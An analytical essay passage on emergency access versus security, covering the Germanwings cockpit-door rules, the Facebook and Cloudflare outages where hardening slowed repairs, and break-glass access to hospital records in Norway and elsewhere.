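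*Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525*, a July 2015 report to the European Commission by the European aviation regulator EASA, found that the people who wrote the cockpit door rules had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

### Who else could have the last word

German airlines, unions, officials and manufacturers examined nine alternatives to the existing cockpit access procedures. The German Aviation Association's *Task Force on Airline Safety* (2015) lists the alternatives and the criteria for judging them. One criterion was that a proposal must not conflict with international law, which gives the people in the cockpit the final decision on opening the door. This counted against several of the options from the start. An airline association has good reason to follow existing law, but the exercise couldn't show whether the law was right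 to give the people in the cockpit that decision.

The most direct remedy was a "super access code" that the person inside could not override. It would probably have let the Germanwings captain in with minutes to spare. But the proposal was to give it to both cockpit and cabin crew, and Germanwings alone employed about 1,750 of them. If they all knew the same code, a hijacker would need to coerce only one. A code that worked for a single flight would be safer, because only the people on board could reveal it. BEA also considered using pilots' fingerprints, or a key that a pilot would take when leaving the cockpit. Either would reduce the risk considerably, because a hijacker would have to seize the right person at the right moment. BEA's claim that a door can't address both threats is therefore too strong if it means that no design could reduce one without greatly increasing the other. But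 none of these measures would show whether the pilot outside is well or is acting under threat.

If the door could be unlocked from the ground, the decision would rest with someone whom neither a hijacker in the cabin nor a pilot in the cockpit could easily reach. But that person would know very little. If an aircraft is descending and not answering its radio while someone hammers on the cockpit door, there might be a suicidal pilot in the cockpit or a hijacker outside it. On 24 March, French controllers declared the distress phase, the most serious level of alert, at 9:40, about a minute before the impact. A dedicated team might have decided sooner. Remote unlocking would also let an attacker who gained control of the link open the door.

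Another option was to put a toilet inside the secure area, so that pilots wouldn't have to pass through the locked door. This seems the most attractive option in principle, because it protects against hijackers without giving one pilot a way to shut out the other. BEA objected that moving the door behind the existing toilet would take away a toilet that passengers need. BDL recommended studying such layouts for new aircraft and advised against changing the locks in the short term.

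A cockpit door lock allows whoever has final control over it to keep everyone else out. The alternatives discussed in 2015 would have given that control to the cabin crew or to someone on the ground, either of whom could misuse it or be threatened. The remaining option was to leave control in the cockpit but prevent any one person from holding it alone.

### The two-person rule, from 2015 to 2026

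Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015). This temporary, non-mandatory bulletin recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. In practice, a flight attendant entered the cockpit whenever one of the two pilots left.

The attendant only needs to open the door, not fly the aircraft or overpower the pilot. Unlike the usual two-person rule, this one lets either person act alone, because the danger lies in keeping the door shut. BEA thought that another person's presence alone might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's train of thought.

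It also warned that the rule could not remove the risk. Trained pilots have failed to stop a colleague, so an attendant could fail too. In 1999 the captain of an EgyptAir flight got back into the cockpit after the relief co-pilot had put the aircraft into a dive. The captain pulled on the controls and asked the co-pilot to help, but the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and 217 people died. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed his aircraft with his co-pilot in the cockpit.

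EASA's task force recommended keeping the rule and evaluating it after a year. Many airlines had used it before the crash, and neither EASA nor its US counterpart knew of any incident caused by having cabin crew in the cockpit. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation, objected in its position paper *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the measures taken after the crash had not begun with a thorough assessment of threats and risks.

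EASA's evaluation was largely a survey of opinion. According to EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016), almost 3,800 people and organisations took part, and 86% of the answers came from individual pilots. To stop them dominating the result, EASA also analysed a smaller group of 268 respondents that included every airline, national authority and trade association that replied. Of these, 165 did not consider the measures effective and appropriate, 81 did, and the rest had no opinion. Among all respondents who saw new risks, the most common concern was harm to security. Others mentioned distraction and stress on cabin crew. EASA cautioned that the respondents might not be representative. The survey also couldn't show whether the rule had caused any incidents.

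In July 2016 EASA relaxed its advice, letting each airline assess the risk of leaving a pilot alone in the cockpit and decide whether to require a second person. Airlines were to consider their screening of pilots, staff turnover, access to psychological support and ability to manage psychological and social risks. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016) reprinted the bulletin for flight operators and added that attendants often learned to open the cockpit door in a five-minute exercise and then forgot how. Such an attendant may not know how to let the captain in, despite having the authority to do so.

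Australia followed in 2018. Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of “Two in the Cockpit” Practice* gives the regulator's reasons, which came from airlines' risk assessments. The airlines thought the rule had little deterrent effect, complicated access to the cockpit and took attendants from their safety duties in the cabin. An attendant might also distract the pilot or touch a switch by accident. The airlines accepted that a second person could help if the remaining pilot fell ill, but judged the new risks to outweigh this benefit.

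On 17 February 2024, the first officer of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville fell ill while the captain was out of the cockpit. The captain tried to return eight minutes after leaving. According to *A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024*, the normal code failed several times and nobody answered the intercom, so he entered the emergency code. Before the timer ran out, the first officer opened the door by hand. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Madrid on Feb 17th 2024, first officer incapacitated* reports that the aircraft had flown for about ten minutes on autopilot with no pilot supervising it. The emergency code was designed for this situation and would have let the captain in even if the first officer hadn't moved. But a second person in the cockpit could have raised the alarm and opened the door much sooner.

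In May 2026 EASA reinstated the two-person rule as its preferred approach. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites the Lufthansa incident, Germanwings, LAM and a 2012 incident at the Dutch airline Transavia. EASA also pointed to experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory, and at European airlines that had kept it voluntarily. It concluded that any risks the rule had introduced did not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. The Australian airlines had concluded the opposite. EASA's bulletin gives no figures, but its conclusion is somewhat more convincing because EASA could draw on a longer record of actual flights.

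The new advice also deals with the problem Claros raised. The second person's duties now explicitly include operating the door until the absent pilot returns, and cabin crew in this role should have more than a year's experience with the airline and training in how to respond if the pilot collapses. The advice remains a recommendation and does not cover aircraft without a spare cockpit seat or flights with fewer than two cabin crew. National authorities can also exempt airlines that show equivalent safety by other means. A pilot left alone on those flights can still refuse to open the door.

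## The Facebook and Cloudflare outages, where security slowed the repair

The outages at Facebook in 2021 and at Cloudflare in 2025 began with ordinary mistakes by engineers, not with an insider turning a security measure against a colleague, as on the Germanwings flight. Measures meant to keep intruders out then slowed the people trying to repair the damage. Both companies admitted this publicly. Facebook decided that the security was worth a slower recovery, while Cloudflare gave more of its staff emergency access.

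### How Facebook disconnected itself

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Facebook (2021) soon ruled out an attack and blamed a faulty change to its own network.

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private network called the backbone, which has tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Engineers often take part of it offline to repair a cable or update a router, a machine that directs traffic. In a longer account the next day, Facebook explained that during one of these routine jobs someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity, but it took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had an audit tool that was supposed to block dangerous commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through. An engineer at the company later gave a talk about the outage, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*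 (Richard, 2022).

A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook has smaller facilities that answer queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These facilities advertise routes so that other networks can find them. A facility that can't reach the data centres withdraws its routes, because its connection is probably bad. This is sensible when one facility has a problem, but when the backbone went down, they all lost contact at once and withdrew their routes. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

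Cloudflare runs a public DNS service, so its engineers could watch the Facebook outage from outside. Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, record a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. By 15:58 the routes to its DNS servers were gone. Apps and users kept retrying, so DNS services around the world received 30 times as many queries as usual. Facebook's routing activity resumed at about 21:00, and facebook.com became reachable by name again at 21:20.

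### Why engineers had to go to the data centres

Facebook's engineers could not inspect the routers remotely because the network they normally used to do so had failed. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the tools they used to investigate outages.

Facebook had an out-of-band route for such an emergency, but it was down too, and the company didn't explain why. In *Re: Facebook post-mortems*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Nussbacher (2021) asked how that route could have failed. Another operator, Hauke Lampe, guessed that Facebook had out-of-band access to only a few outward-facing routers in each data centre, because a separate connection to every rack would cost too much. Access to those few routers wouldn't help much if the error had also removed the routes inside the building. Nussbacher objected that a route isn't out-of-band if it depends on the network's own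 internal addresses.

Neither of them had inside information, but Nussbacher's objection suggests that it would be useful to turn off the main network and see whether the other route still works. Facebook ran regular "storm" drills in which engineers took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never tested at the scale it needed by simulating the loss of the entire backbone.

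The company therefore sent people to the data centres. Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and had designed the hardware and routers to resist changes even by someone with physical access. These are reasonable precautions against a burglar or a corrupt technician, but on 4 October they also delayed the repair team, who had to go through the secure access procedures before they could confirm the fault and restore the backbone.

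According to a *New York Times* report republished by the NZ Herald, digital badges stopped working and some employees couldn't get into buildings or conference rooms. Security engineers said they couldn't reach server areas to assess the outage. Facebook's internal communications platform was also down, so some employees used Zoom and Discord instead. An internal memo described sending a small team to the data centre in Santa Clara, California, to try a "manual reset". Bakker (2021), in *Disaster Recovery Process*, quotes a correction saying that physical security had caused the team problems but that they hadn't needed a saw or grinder, contrary to a popular story that they cut their way in.

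After engineers restored the backbone, they still couldn't turn everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the electrical systems. Staff had practised increasing the load gradually in the storm drills, and the services came back without another general failure. The drills seem to have worked well for the part of the emergency they covered.

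### What the hardening cost Facebook

Facebook acknowledged that its hardening had slowed the repair, but judged that much better day-to-day security was "worth it" even if it meant slower recovery from a "hopefully rare event".

Knowing how much the hardening slowed the recovery would help in assessing this judgement. About five hours and 40 minutes passed between the first routing changes and the return of DNS, but the hardening can explain only part of that. Because both the normal and the out-of-band routes were down, engineers would have had to travel to the data centres and diagnose the fault without their usual tools even if there had been no hardening. For the sake of security, Facebook chose to risk the extra time they would need to get into the buildings and change the routers.

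The badges are harder to classify. A reader that refuses everyone because its server is unreachable isn't enforcing a limit that anyone chose. (The newspaper doesn't say why the badges failed, though this seems the likeliest explanation.)

Facebook did not publish when the engineers set out, arrived, got inside or first logged in to a router, so the hardening might have delayed the repair by ten minutes or by three hours. The tradeoff would be easy if the delay was only ten minutes. A delay of three hours would be serious, but a company that holds so many people's private messages might still accept it.

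Facebook also framed the choice too narrowly when it compared strong security and slow recovery with weaker security and fast recovery. It could have left its doors and routers unchanged and built a more independent out-of-band route. An attacker might have found this second route, but the engineers might not have needed to travel.

The company, which renamed itself Meta later that month, has since put a lot of work into recovery. *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, by Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, describes how Meta's engineers look for circular dependencies, in which two systems each need the other to run. A circular dependency may go unnoticed for years while both systems are running, but if both stop, neither can start again.

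Meta discovered a circular dependency during an incident. Its scheduler, a program that starts and stops other programs across a group of machines, kept its records in a storage system. Through an oversight, the scheduler had also come to manage that system. A faulty update caused the scheduler to stop programs that should have been running, including the storage system, and without its records the scheduler stopped working too. Engineers couldn't reverse the update in the usual way because that required the scheduler. Instead they used Belljar, a set of tools that can start programs without a scheduler, to launch a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code switched off. This copy restarted everything else.

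Meta had been releasing the update in stages, so only one data centre failed. Engineers moved users' traffic elsewhere, and most users saw only a short interruption. Lopreiato and colleagues report that Meta then moved the storage under a different scheduler and made regular drills with Belljar mandatory, because engineers rarely use it otherwise. They are describing their own employer's success, but in enough detail to be informative. They don't mention making buildings or routers easier to get into. Meta may therefore have kept the tradeoff it defended in 2021, while making it less likely that anyone has to rush to a data centre.

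### Cloudflare's two outages in 2025

Cloudflare has servers in hundreds of cities that sit between websites and their visitors. They block attacks and store copies of pages to load them faster. When the servers fail, customers' websites become unreachable. An outage on 18 November 2025 affected ChatGPT, Spotify and Zoom in this way, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

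The outage began with an attempt to tighten access. Cloudflare's engineers were moving queries to one of its databases from a shared system account to the accounts of the users who made them. They could then set permissions for each user separately, which is a step towards least privilege. One of the permission changes caused a query that built a file for detecting bots to return duplicate entries, as the company's chief executive recounts in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic. With the duplicates, it exceeded the limit of 200 that Cloudflare's traffic-routing software could accept, and the software crashed.

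| Time (UTC) | 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' websites begin to return errors |
| 11:32 | Engineers start to investigate |
| 13:05 | They set up a bypass for the login service and a data store it relies on |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the bot-detection file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the distribution of new files and test an old one |
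| 14:30 | They deploy a good file everywhere, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are working |

The main failure lasted about three hours. Cloudflare's later resilience plan gives the length as about two hours and ten minutes and doesn't explain the difference. Prince calls it the first outage since 2019 to stop most of the company's core traffic, but he gives no percentage.

Engineers spent most of that time looking for the cause. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of its machines had the new permissions. Good and bad files therefore went out in an unpredictable order, and the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on entirely separate infrastructure, also went down. This was a coincidence, but it made an attack seem more likely.

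The second outage, on 5 December, also began with security work. Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, by having its firewall inspect more of each request. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the increase, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch. They had often used this switch, but never on this type of rule, and it exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of its web traffic.

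Using a kill switch, a control that lets people halt part of a system, caused Cloudflare's December 5 outage. The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein still defends kill switches in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity. He argues that systems will always behave in unexpected ways, and that engineers can respond better if they have more ways to change a running system. But every such feature adds complexity and can fail in ways nobody foresaw, so a company that relies on a kill switch needs to test it on each type of thing it might have to stop.

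### How Cloudflare's security got in the way

Cloudflare protects its internal systems with the same zero-trust products it sells. One of these, called Access, checks people's identity before they can open an application. In November, Access relied on a data store called Workers KV, which in turn relied on the traffic-routing software that had crashed. An engineer trying to repair the routing software might therefore have needed that same software to sign in. Most attempts to log in through Access failed until 13:05, although people who had already signed in could keep working.

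Customers had much the same problem. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that distinguishes people from bots, and Turnstile was down. Most customers couldn't sign in to change their websites' settings when they most needed to.

Two weeks after the second outage, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to prevent more. It acknowledged that in both outages the company's security systems had kept staff from tools they needed for the repair, and that circular dependencies had sometimes added to the delay. Cloudflare still thought that fine-grained access controls were "the right thing to do". Its earlier reports on the two outages hadn't mentioned that staff had trouble getting access, though the December report had promised "streamlined" emergency access.

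In November, Access logins recovered 85 minutes before the main fix, so failed logins can't directly explain the delay after that point. Some engineers could evidently change live systems even earlier, since they set up the 13:05 bypass while most logins were still failing.

Prince gave other reasons for the delay in reply to a question from gucci-on-fleek, a user of the technology forum Hacker News. The team had first suspected an attack. Then they had no way to insert a good file into the queue that distributed it, and they had to restart software on many machines. Another user speculated that staff in London couldn't sign in to their own systems.

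None of the reasons Prince gave is a limit on access. Nobody had built the tool needed to correct the queue, so even an engineer with every permission in the company would have been stuck. The missing tool probably accounts for much of the 47 minutes between identifying the file and stopping its distribution. Access limits could still have prolonged the search for the cause, because engineers who can't open their monitoring tools take longer to see that there is no attack. Cloudflare hasn't published anything that shows how often this happened.

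In December the possible delay was much shorter. Automated alerts went off at 08:50 and engineers reversed the change at 09:11, so diagnosis, signing in and deciding what to do took 21 minutes at most. Traffic was back to normal a minute later. Cloudflare says it identified the problem shortly after the change, and most of its traffic was still flowing, so access limits may well explain a larger share of the delay than they did in November. Checking this would require knowing when somebody first tried to reverse the change, which Cloudflare doesn't report.

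### The repair that Cloudflare finished in spring 2026

Cloudflare said in its report on the finished programme that before the outages only "a handful of people" could use its emergency access, which covered only a few tools. If the normal login service failed, almost all of the company's engineers could do nothing, even if they understood the problem well.

Cloudflare's engineers first listed the tools they would need to see what was going wrong, debug it and change live systems. They then built backup ways to authorise people for 18 key services and wrote emergency scripts. After exercises in small teams, the company held a drill across its engineering department on 7 April 2026, in which more than 200 staff took part. Automated checks can confirm that an emergency route works, but people need practice to use it under pressure.

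Cloudflare deliberately widened access with these changes, so more people can now reach more tools when the usual checks are not working. The custodian calculation used an invented 0.1% annual chance that any one person is corrupt. At that rate, a group of five has a 0.5% chance of including at least one corrupt member, and a group of 200 has an 18% chance.

That comparison probably exaggerates the added risk. Some people in the drill may not have emergency access, and many of these engineers presumably work on the same systems every day. A corrupt engineer with ordinary access to a service doesn't gain much from a second way in, unless it has weaker checks or leaves a poorer record. People may also start using the emergency route for convenience. Cloudflare hasn't said how many people hold emergency access, whether a second person must approve its use, or where the logs go if the normal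 logging system is down.

Extra people can't help when the login system they share fails, so the backup authorisation is the more important of the two changes, provided it doesn't depend on the network it is meant to restore. Cloudflare clearly had this problem in mind, but it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check whether the backup avoids it.

Other parts of the programme should make emergencies rarer. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, watches for errors and reverses bad changes automatically. If its software can't read a new file, the software keeps using the old one. Cloudflare says a repeat of November's mistake would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

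Gradual release would slow emergency fixes, though, if it applied to every change. The system that spread December's mistake around the world within seconds also spread the correction in about a minute. Engineers therefore need some way to skip the stages when they are sure of a fix. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" changes no longer go out instantly, which allows for such exceptions.

The programme also caused an outage. On 20 February 2026, some customers who use their own internet addresses with Cloudflare lost their connections (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). Staff had been removing address ranges by hand when customers asked, and engineers were automating the job to make it safer. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Hochstein, 2026) explains the bug. The new software requested a list of the ranges awaiting deletion from a server but left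 part of the request blank, so the server returned every range and the software began deleting ones that were in use.

Full recovery took about six hours. Some customers restored their own service through the dashboard, while others had to wait for Cloudflare's engineers. The same programme included a system for quickly restoring a known good state, but it wasn't ready. Someone removing one customer's addresses by hand might also have made a mistake, but probably not for so many customers at once. General Alexander's case for replacing the NSA's administrators with automation has the same weakness, because an automated mistake can affect more systems at once than a manual one.

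### How often outages and attacks happen

Facebook and Cloudflare could both be right, because the value of emergency access depends on how often people need it. Suppose that staff lose their normal access during an outage *f* times a year, and that a new emergency route would shorten each of these outages by *d* hours. Suppose also that the route would allow *b* additional successful attacks a year, each as harmful as *H* hours of downtime. The route is worth having if

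$$f \times d > b \times H.$$

Suppose an attack is as bad as 100 hours of downtime. A company that expects one such outage every ten years, and could save two hours each time with an emergency route, benefits from the route only if it leads to less than one extra attack every 500 years. A company that has two such outages a year, and could shorten each by half an hour, can tolerate up to one extra attack every 100 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company with rare outages needs a much safer emergency route to justify building one.

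Facebook's judgement assumes that *f* is low. The company called the event "hopefully rare" but gave no estimate. The *New York Times* reported that Facebook's previous major outage was in 2019, when a technical error affected its sites for 24 hours, but didn't say whether engineers had trouble getting access then.

Cloudflare had two such outages in less than three weeks, so it had good reason to assume a higher rate. But Surfing Complexity warns against inferring much from two outages close together. If twelve plane crashes happen at random times in a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is only about 0.005%, so clusters are normal even when nothing has got worse. Cloudflare has smaller failures fairly often. It reported an outage of its public DNS service in July 2025 and one of its dashboard in September, and its *post mortem* page lists a routing error from January 2026.

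These smaller failures have continued since the programme ended. outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026), a copy of an official status notice, reports that on 3 December 2026 new connections were failing in two of the products that link companies' servers and devices to Cloudflare's network. The notice doesn't give a cause or state whether Cloudflare's own staff had difficulty. If gradual releases do make large outages rarer, wide emergency access will bring less benefit for the same insider risk, and Cloudflare would have reason to review periodically who has it.

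There is even less evidence about attacks. Neither company has said how many insiders or intruders its hardening has stopped, and a company that has seen few attacks can't easily tell whether its defences deterred attackers or nobody tried. The harm from an attack probably also differs between the two companies. Facebook can't take back private messages once they leak, which makes *H* large and supports its caution. An attacker inside Cloudflare could also do great damage, but Cloudflare's customers pay it to keep their websites running, so it has a stronger commercial reason than Facebook to care about each hour of downtime.

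Much of the cost of an outage falls on people outside the company. During Facebook's outage, the owner of a food-delivery service in Delhi couldn't take orders because he received them through WhatsApp, and an Irish clothing company reported losing thousands in sales. Facebook did not say whether it had counted losses like these when it decided that tighter security was worth a slower recovery.

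## Emergency access to hospital records

After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare gave more engineers emergency access. Hospitals have relied on such access for much longer, and at some, staff override their normal access limits every day. Hospital logs are some of the best evidence of how people behave when they can grant themselves access.

### Why hospitals can't rely on least privilege

Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious woman who takes a blood thinner. The doctor on duty has never treated her and hasn't been given access to her record. She can't tell him about the drug or give him permission to look it up. If the system blocks him until an administrator assigns her to his care, the delay could kill her.

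Most cases are less dramatic. A patient's diagnosis may change several times, and each change can bring in another ward or specialist. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians need a way to bypass them in emergencies and other unexpected situations. Hystad's *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to hospital records, repeats Rostad's point that most safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling and nuclear plants, refuse access when in doubt, whereas a hospital should allow it.

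Hystad also cites a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. Of these, 26.5% said a lack of access had stopped them from doing some of their work. But 17.6% admitted that they had at least once read a patient's record out of curiosity or for some other reason they couldn't justify.

Rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of medical data, require hospitals to let only authorised people and programs access electronic health information. They also require "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii); Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical safeguards*, 2009). The requirement is still in the continuously updated online edition, eCFR's *Technical safeguards*. Automatic logoff, the next item on the list, is only "addressable",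 which means a hospital may adopt a reasonable alternative. The emergency clause doesn't define an emergency or prescribe a method, so a hospital could comply with a button in its software or a password in a sealed envelope.

### How emergency access works

In a typical system, the doctor searches for the unconscious woman and gets a warning that he has no registered role in her care. To continue, he must give a reason, and the record then opens immediately, without anyone else's approval. The system logs who he is, when he opened the record, what he read and the reason he gave. Later, someone reviews the log and asks him about anything that looks wrong.

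Some systems make misuse harder. Hystad's examples include making the user retype a password, opening only part of the record at a time and ending access after a fixed period. The basic procedure has changed little. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes a recent design for a card that gives clinicians access to a patient's medical information. Its "Break Glass" option, for patients who can't consent, again involves a stated reason, an automatic log and a later review.

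Norwegian hospitals often give staff two ways to open records outside their normal access. In DIPS, a widely used record system, "blue light" access is for emergencies, and the user must explain the reason in writing. "Green light" access is for legitimate work that the normal rules don't cover, such as answering a call from a patient's relatives or giving an opinion for another ward, and the user picks a reason from a list. Under Norway's code for the health sector, hospitals should follow up every use of emergency access as a deviation from normal practice, but staff use green-light access far more often.

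### Permitting first and auditing afterwards

The computer scientist Dean Povey called this kind of approach optimistic. In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999), he wrote that security systems rarely account for the risks of *not* granting access. His own system treats each access as legitimate and provides for audit and recovery when it turns out not to be.

Optimistic security is attractive because it lets one person act at once, whereas a two-person rule would leave the doctor waiting for a colleague to answer the phone. The patient's privacy depends mainly on the doctor knowing that he will have to answer for what he does. *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (2006), from Microsoft Research, makes this argument about security in general. It says that "real security is about punishment, not about locks", since houses are easy to break into and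 some people don't even lock theirs.

For emergency access to work, the hospital must be able to identify the user, since it can't question or punish an unknown person. Someone must also review the log often enough that a snooper expects to be caught. If the access was wrong, the hospital must be able to undo the damage. It can restore an altered prescription if the patient hasn't yet received the wrong dose. But it can't reverse a loss of privacy once a snooper has read a record, so it depends almost entirely on identification and review to protect privacy.

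### When the exception became routine

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that made extensive use of exceptions. They found that staff used these too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. They also judged that auditing the logs for misuse was infeasible, because the logs were huge and many of the recorded reasons were predefined or uninformative.

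Hystad gives figures from Rostad's later thesis, which probably draws on the same research. They cover one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. Everyday exceptions made up 17% of all record views (54,096 uses), and true emergency access made up 0.07% (67 uses). These figures are inconsistent, because 54,096 is 17% of about 318,000, while 67 is 0.07% of about 96,000.

The figures 54,096 and 67 most likely refer to numbers of patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of ways to detect misuse, describes a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves to open records, and had done so for about half of 100,000 patients. If this is the same study, staff exceeded the normal limits for about half of the patients but declared an emergency for fewer than one in a thousand.

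A separate project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found that everyday exceptions accounted for about 15% of all opened documents. About a third of the staff who used them most didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. Of 17 frequent users interviewed, roughly half called the procedure irritating and the others said you get used to it.

One would expect this of a warning that appears about once in every six or seven attempts and is nearly always wrong. The guards at Y-12 learned to ignore their alarms for the same reason. A clinician who has already clicked through the warning ten times that day probably won't stop to think about the eleventh, and a reviewer who sees the same standard reason thousands of times learns nothing from it.

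The logs could still help designers improve the normal access rules. Rostad and Edsberg used the more informative reasons to work out which staff needs those rules should meet. If the staff of one ward keep making exceptions for patients of another, the normal rules are probably too tight there. Designers can find that pattern even in a log that is too big for anyone to find a snooper in it.

### Whether anyone reads the log

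*Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 report by Norway's national audit office (Riksrevisjonen), examined four large hospital trusts. The auditors watched staff use the record systems in four departments of each trust.

Staff in three of four departments at Oslo University Hospital said they had borrowed one another's user names and passwords, so a log entry could record the wrong person. At the University Hospital of North Norway, once one employee had used an everyday exception to open a record, other staff could open it for 24 hours without giving a reason.

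The systems in all four trusts accepted any word, or even a single character, as an explanation for access. Staff also complained that the predefined reasons didn't match their work. Someone who can't find a true reason on the list has to pick a false one, which makes it hard to tell legitimate access from misuse.

The hospitals rarely checked their access logs. The North Norway hospital had carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim estimated that it did about ten a year. Most checks followed a request from a patient. Riksrevisjonen concluded that whether a hospital discovered snooping would be almost a matter of chance. The North Norway hospital had nevertheless registered 22 breaches of its rules on patient records, after which it dismissed two people and gave nine a written warning.

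The volume explains much of this. Oslo University Hospital, which includes Rikshospitalet, reported more than 100 million record look-ups a year. If 15% of them were exceptions and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the reviews would take 250,000 hours a year, or about 150 full-time staff. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis that simulated the problem, found a complete audit infeasible at a large hospital and suggested that checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job.

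Reviewing true emergencies is much easier. If the eight hospitals in Rostad's research had 67 in a month, spending ten minutes on each would take about 11 hours. At the time of the 2014 audit, Bergen's hospital trust was reviewing its emergency-access log every month, although its other checks were sporadic. Two of the four trusts, Oslo and St. Olavs, weren't using the separate emergency route. In Oslo's version of DIPS, the everyday exception gave staff almost as much access as the emergency route would have.

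Software can narrow the search. A pilot project in Oslo, which ended in 2012, scored about 7.3 million look-ups against eight patterns that might indicate snooping. Of these, 150 scored especially high, and the hospital passed 29 to the heads of clinics for follow-up, few enough for managers to investigate. The pilot doesn't show how many improper look-ups the software missed, which would be hard to find out without checking a sample of the others by hand.

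Swedish law requires all care providers to review their logs systematically, according to *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from the Swedish data protection authority (IMY). Most of the Norwegian evidence is more than ten years old, and hospitals with better software may now do much better than the four that Riksrevisjonen examined.

### How much abuse there is

With so little review, the logs can't show how often staff abuse their access. Surveys suggest that snooping is fairly common. Hystad also cites a study of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, in which 13.6% said they had read confidential patient information without a professional reason. At a Swedish university hospital, 40 of 41 interviewees said that colleagues did so. But neither survey separates emergency access from normal access, and a nurse who wants to snoop on a patient in her own ward may not need emergency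 access. It could therefore account for very little of the abuse.

Logging can also deter honest staff. In the 2008 survey, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. In the Oslo study, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the log had stopped them in this way. Emergency access exists to keep clinicians from going without records they need, and logging creates the same problem on a smaller scale when it deters them from opening records they have the right to read. A hospital that punishes people for honest mistakes in using emergency access would presumably make this problem worse.

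### How tight the normal limits should be

Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare too little access to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs. Emergency access prevents the worst of this, which is reason enough for hospitals to have it. But it can also hide how badly the normal rules fit the work. Each time a hospital tightens those rules, staff use emergency access more often, the log grows, and each entry gets less attention. Past some point, a stricter rule protects patients less, because staff click through the warning out of habit and a snooper is harder to spot among thousands of colleagues with legitimate reasons for access.

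One remedy is to make normal access follow the patient's treatment, so that a referral or a planned operation opens the record to the people involved. The Norwegian simulation predicted that this would probably ease the audit problem, but the results were disappointing when Sørlandet Hospital introduced such a system in 2012. The software couldn't follow every kind of treatment, and staff found the remaining exceptions cumbersome, so the hospital gave them wider normal access than it had wanted to. Hystad's panels of staff and system administrators still thought extensive use of exceptions was necessary, and they reported that nobody followed up the logs systematically.

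Widening normal access can be reasonable if it covers work that staff were already doing through exceptions. Staff no longer have to state a reason for that access, but the reasons they gave meant little, and the remaining exceptions may be few enough to review. The hospital also loses some protection against snoopers who would have hesitated at a warning.

### When the harm can't be undone

Let *p* be the share of emergency requests that are illegitimate, *L* the harm that remains after the organisation has reviewed and repaired a wrongful access, and *D* the harm of refusing a legitimate request. Permitting first is better than refusing if

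$$p \times L < (1-p) \times D.$$

If a wrongful refusal is on average 100 times as harmful as a wrongful look at a record, granting access first and reviewing it later is better unless more than about 99% of requests are illegitimate. This is why hospitals can tolerate such poor review. If a leak is 10,000 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, granting access first is worse once more than about one request in 10,000 is illegitimate.

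Review normally deters abuse, which lowers *p*, and allows repairs, which lowers *L*. The theft of a secret, such as a copy of an AI model's weights, can't be repaired, so review can help only by deterring it. Deterrence is weak against a thief who uses someone else's password or leaves the country before anyone reads the log, and it does nothing to stop someone who accepts the consequences. Edward Snowden publicly identified himself as the source of the NSA documents within days of the first stories.

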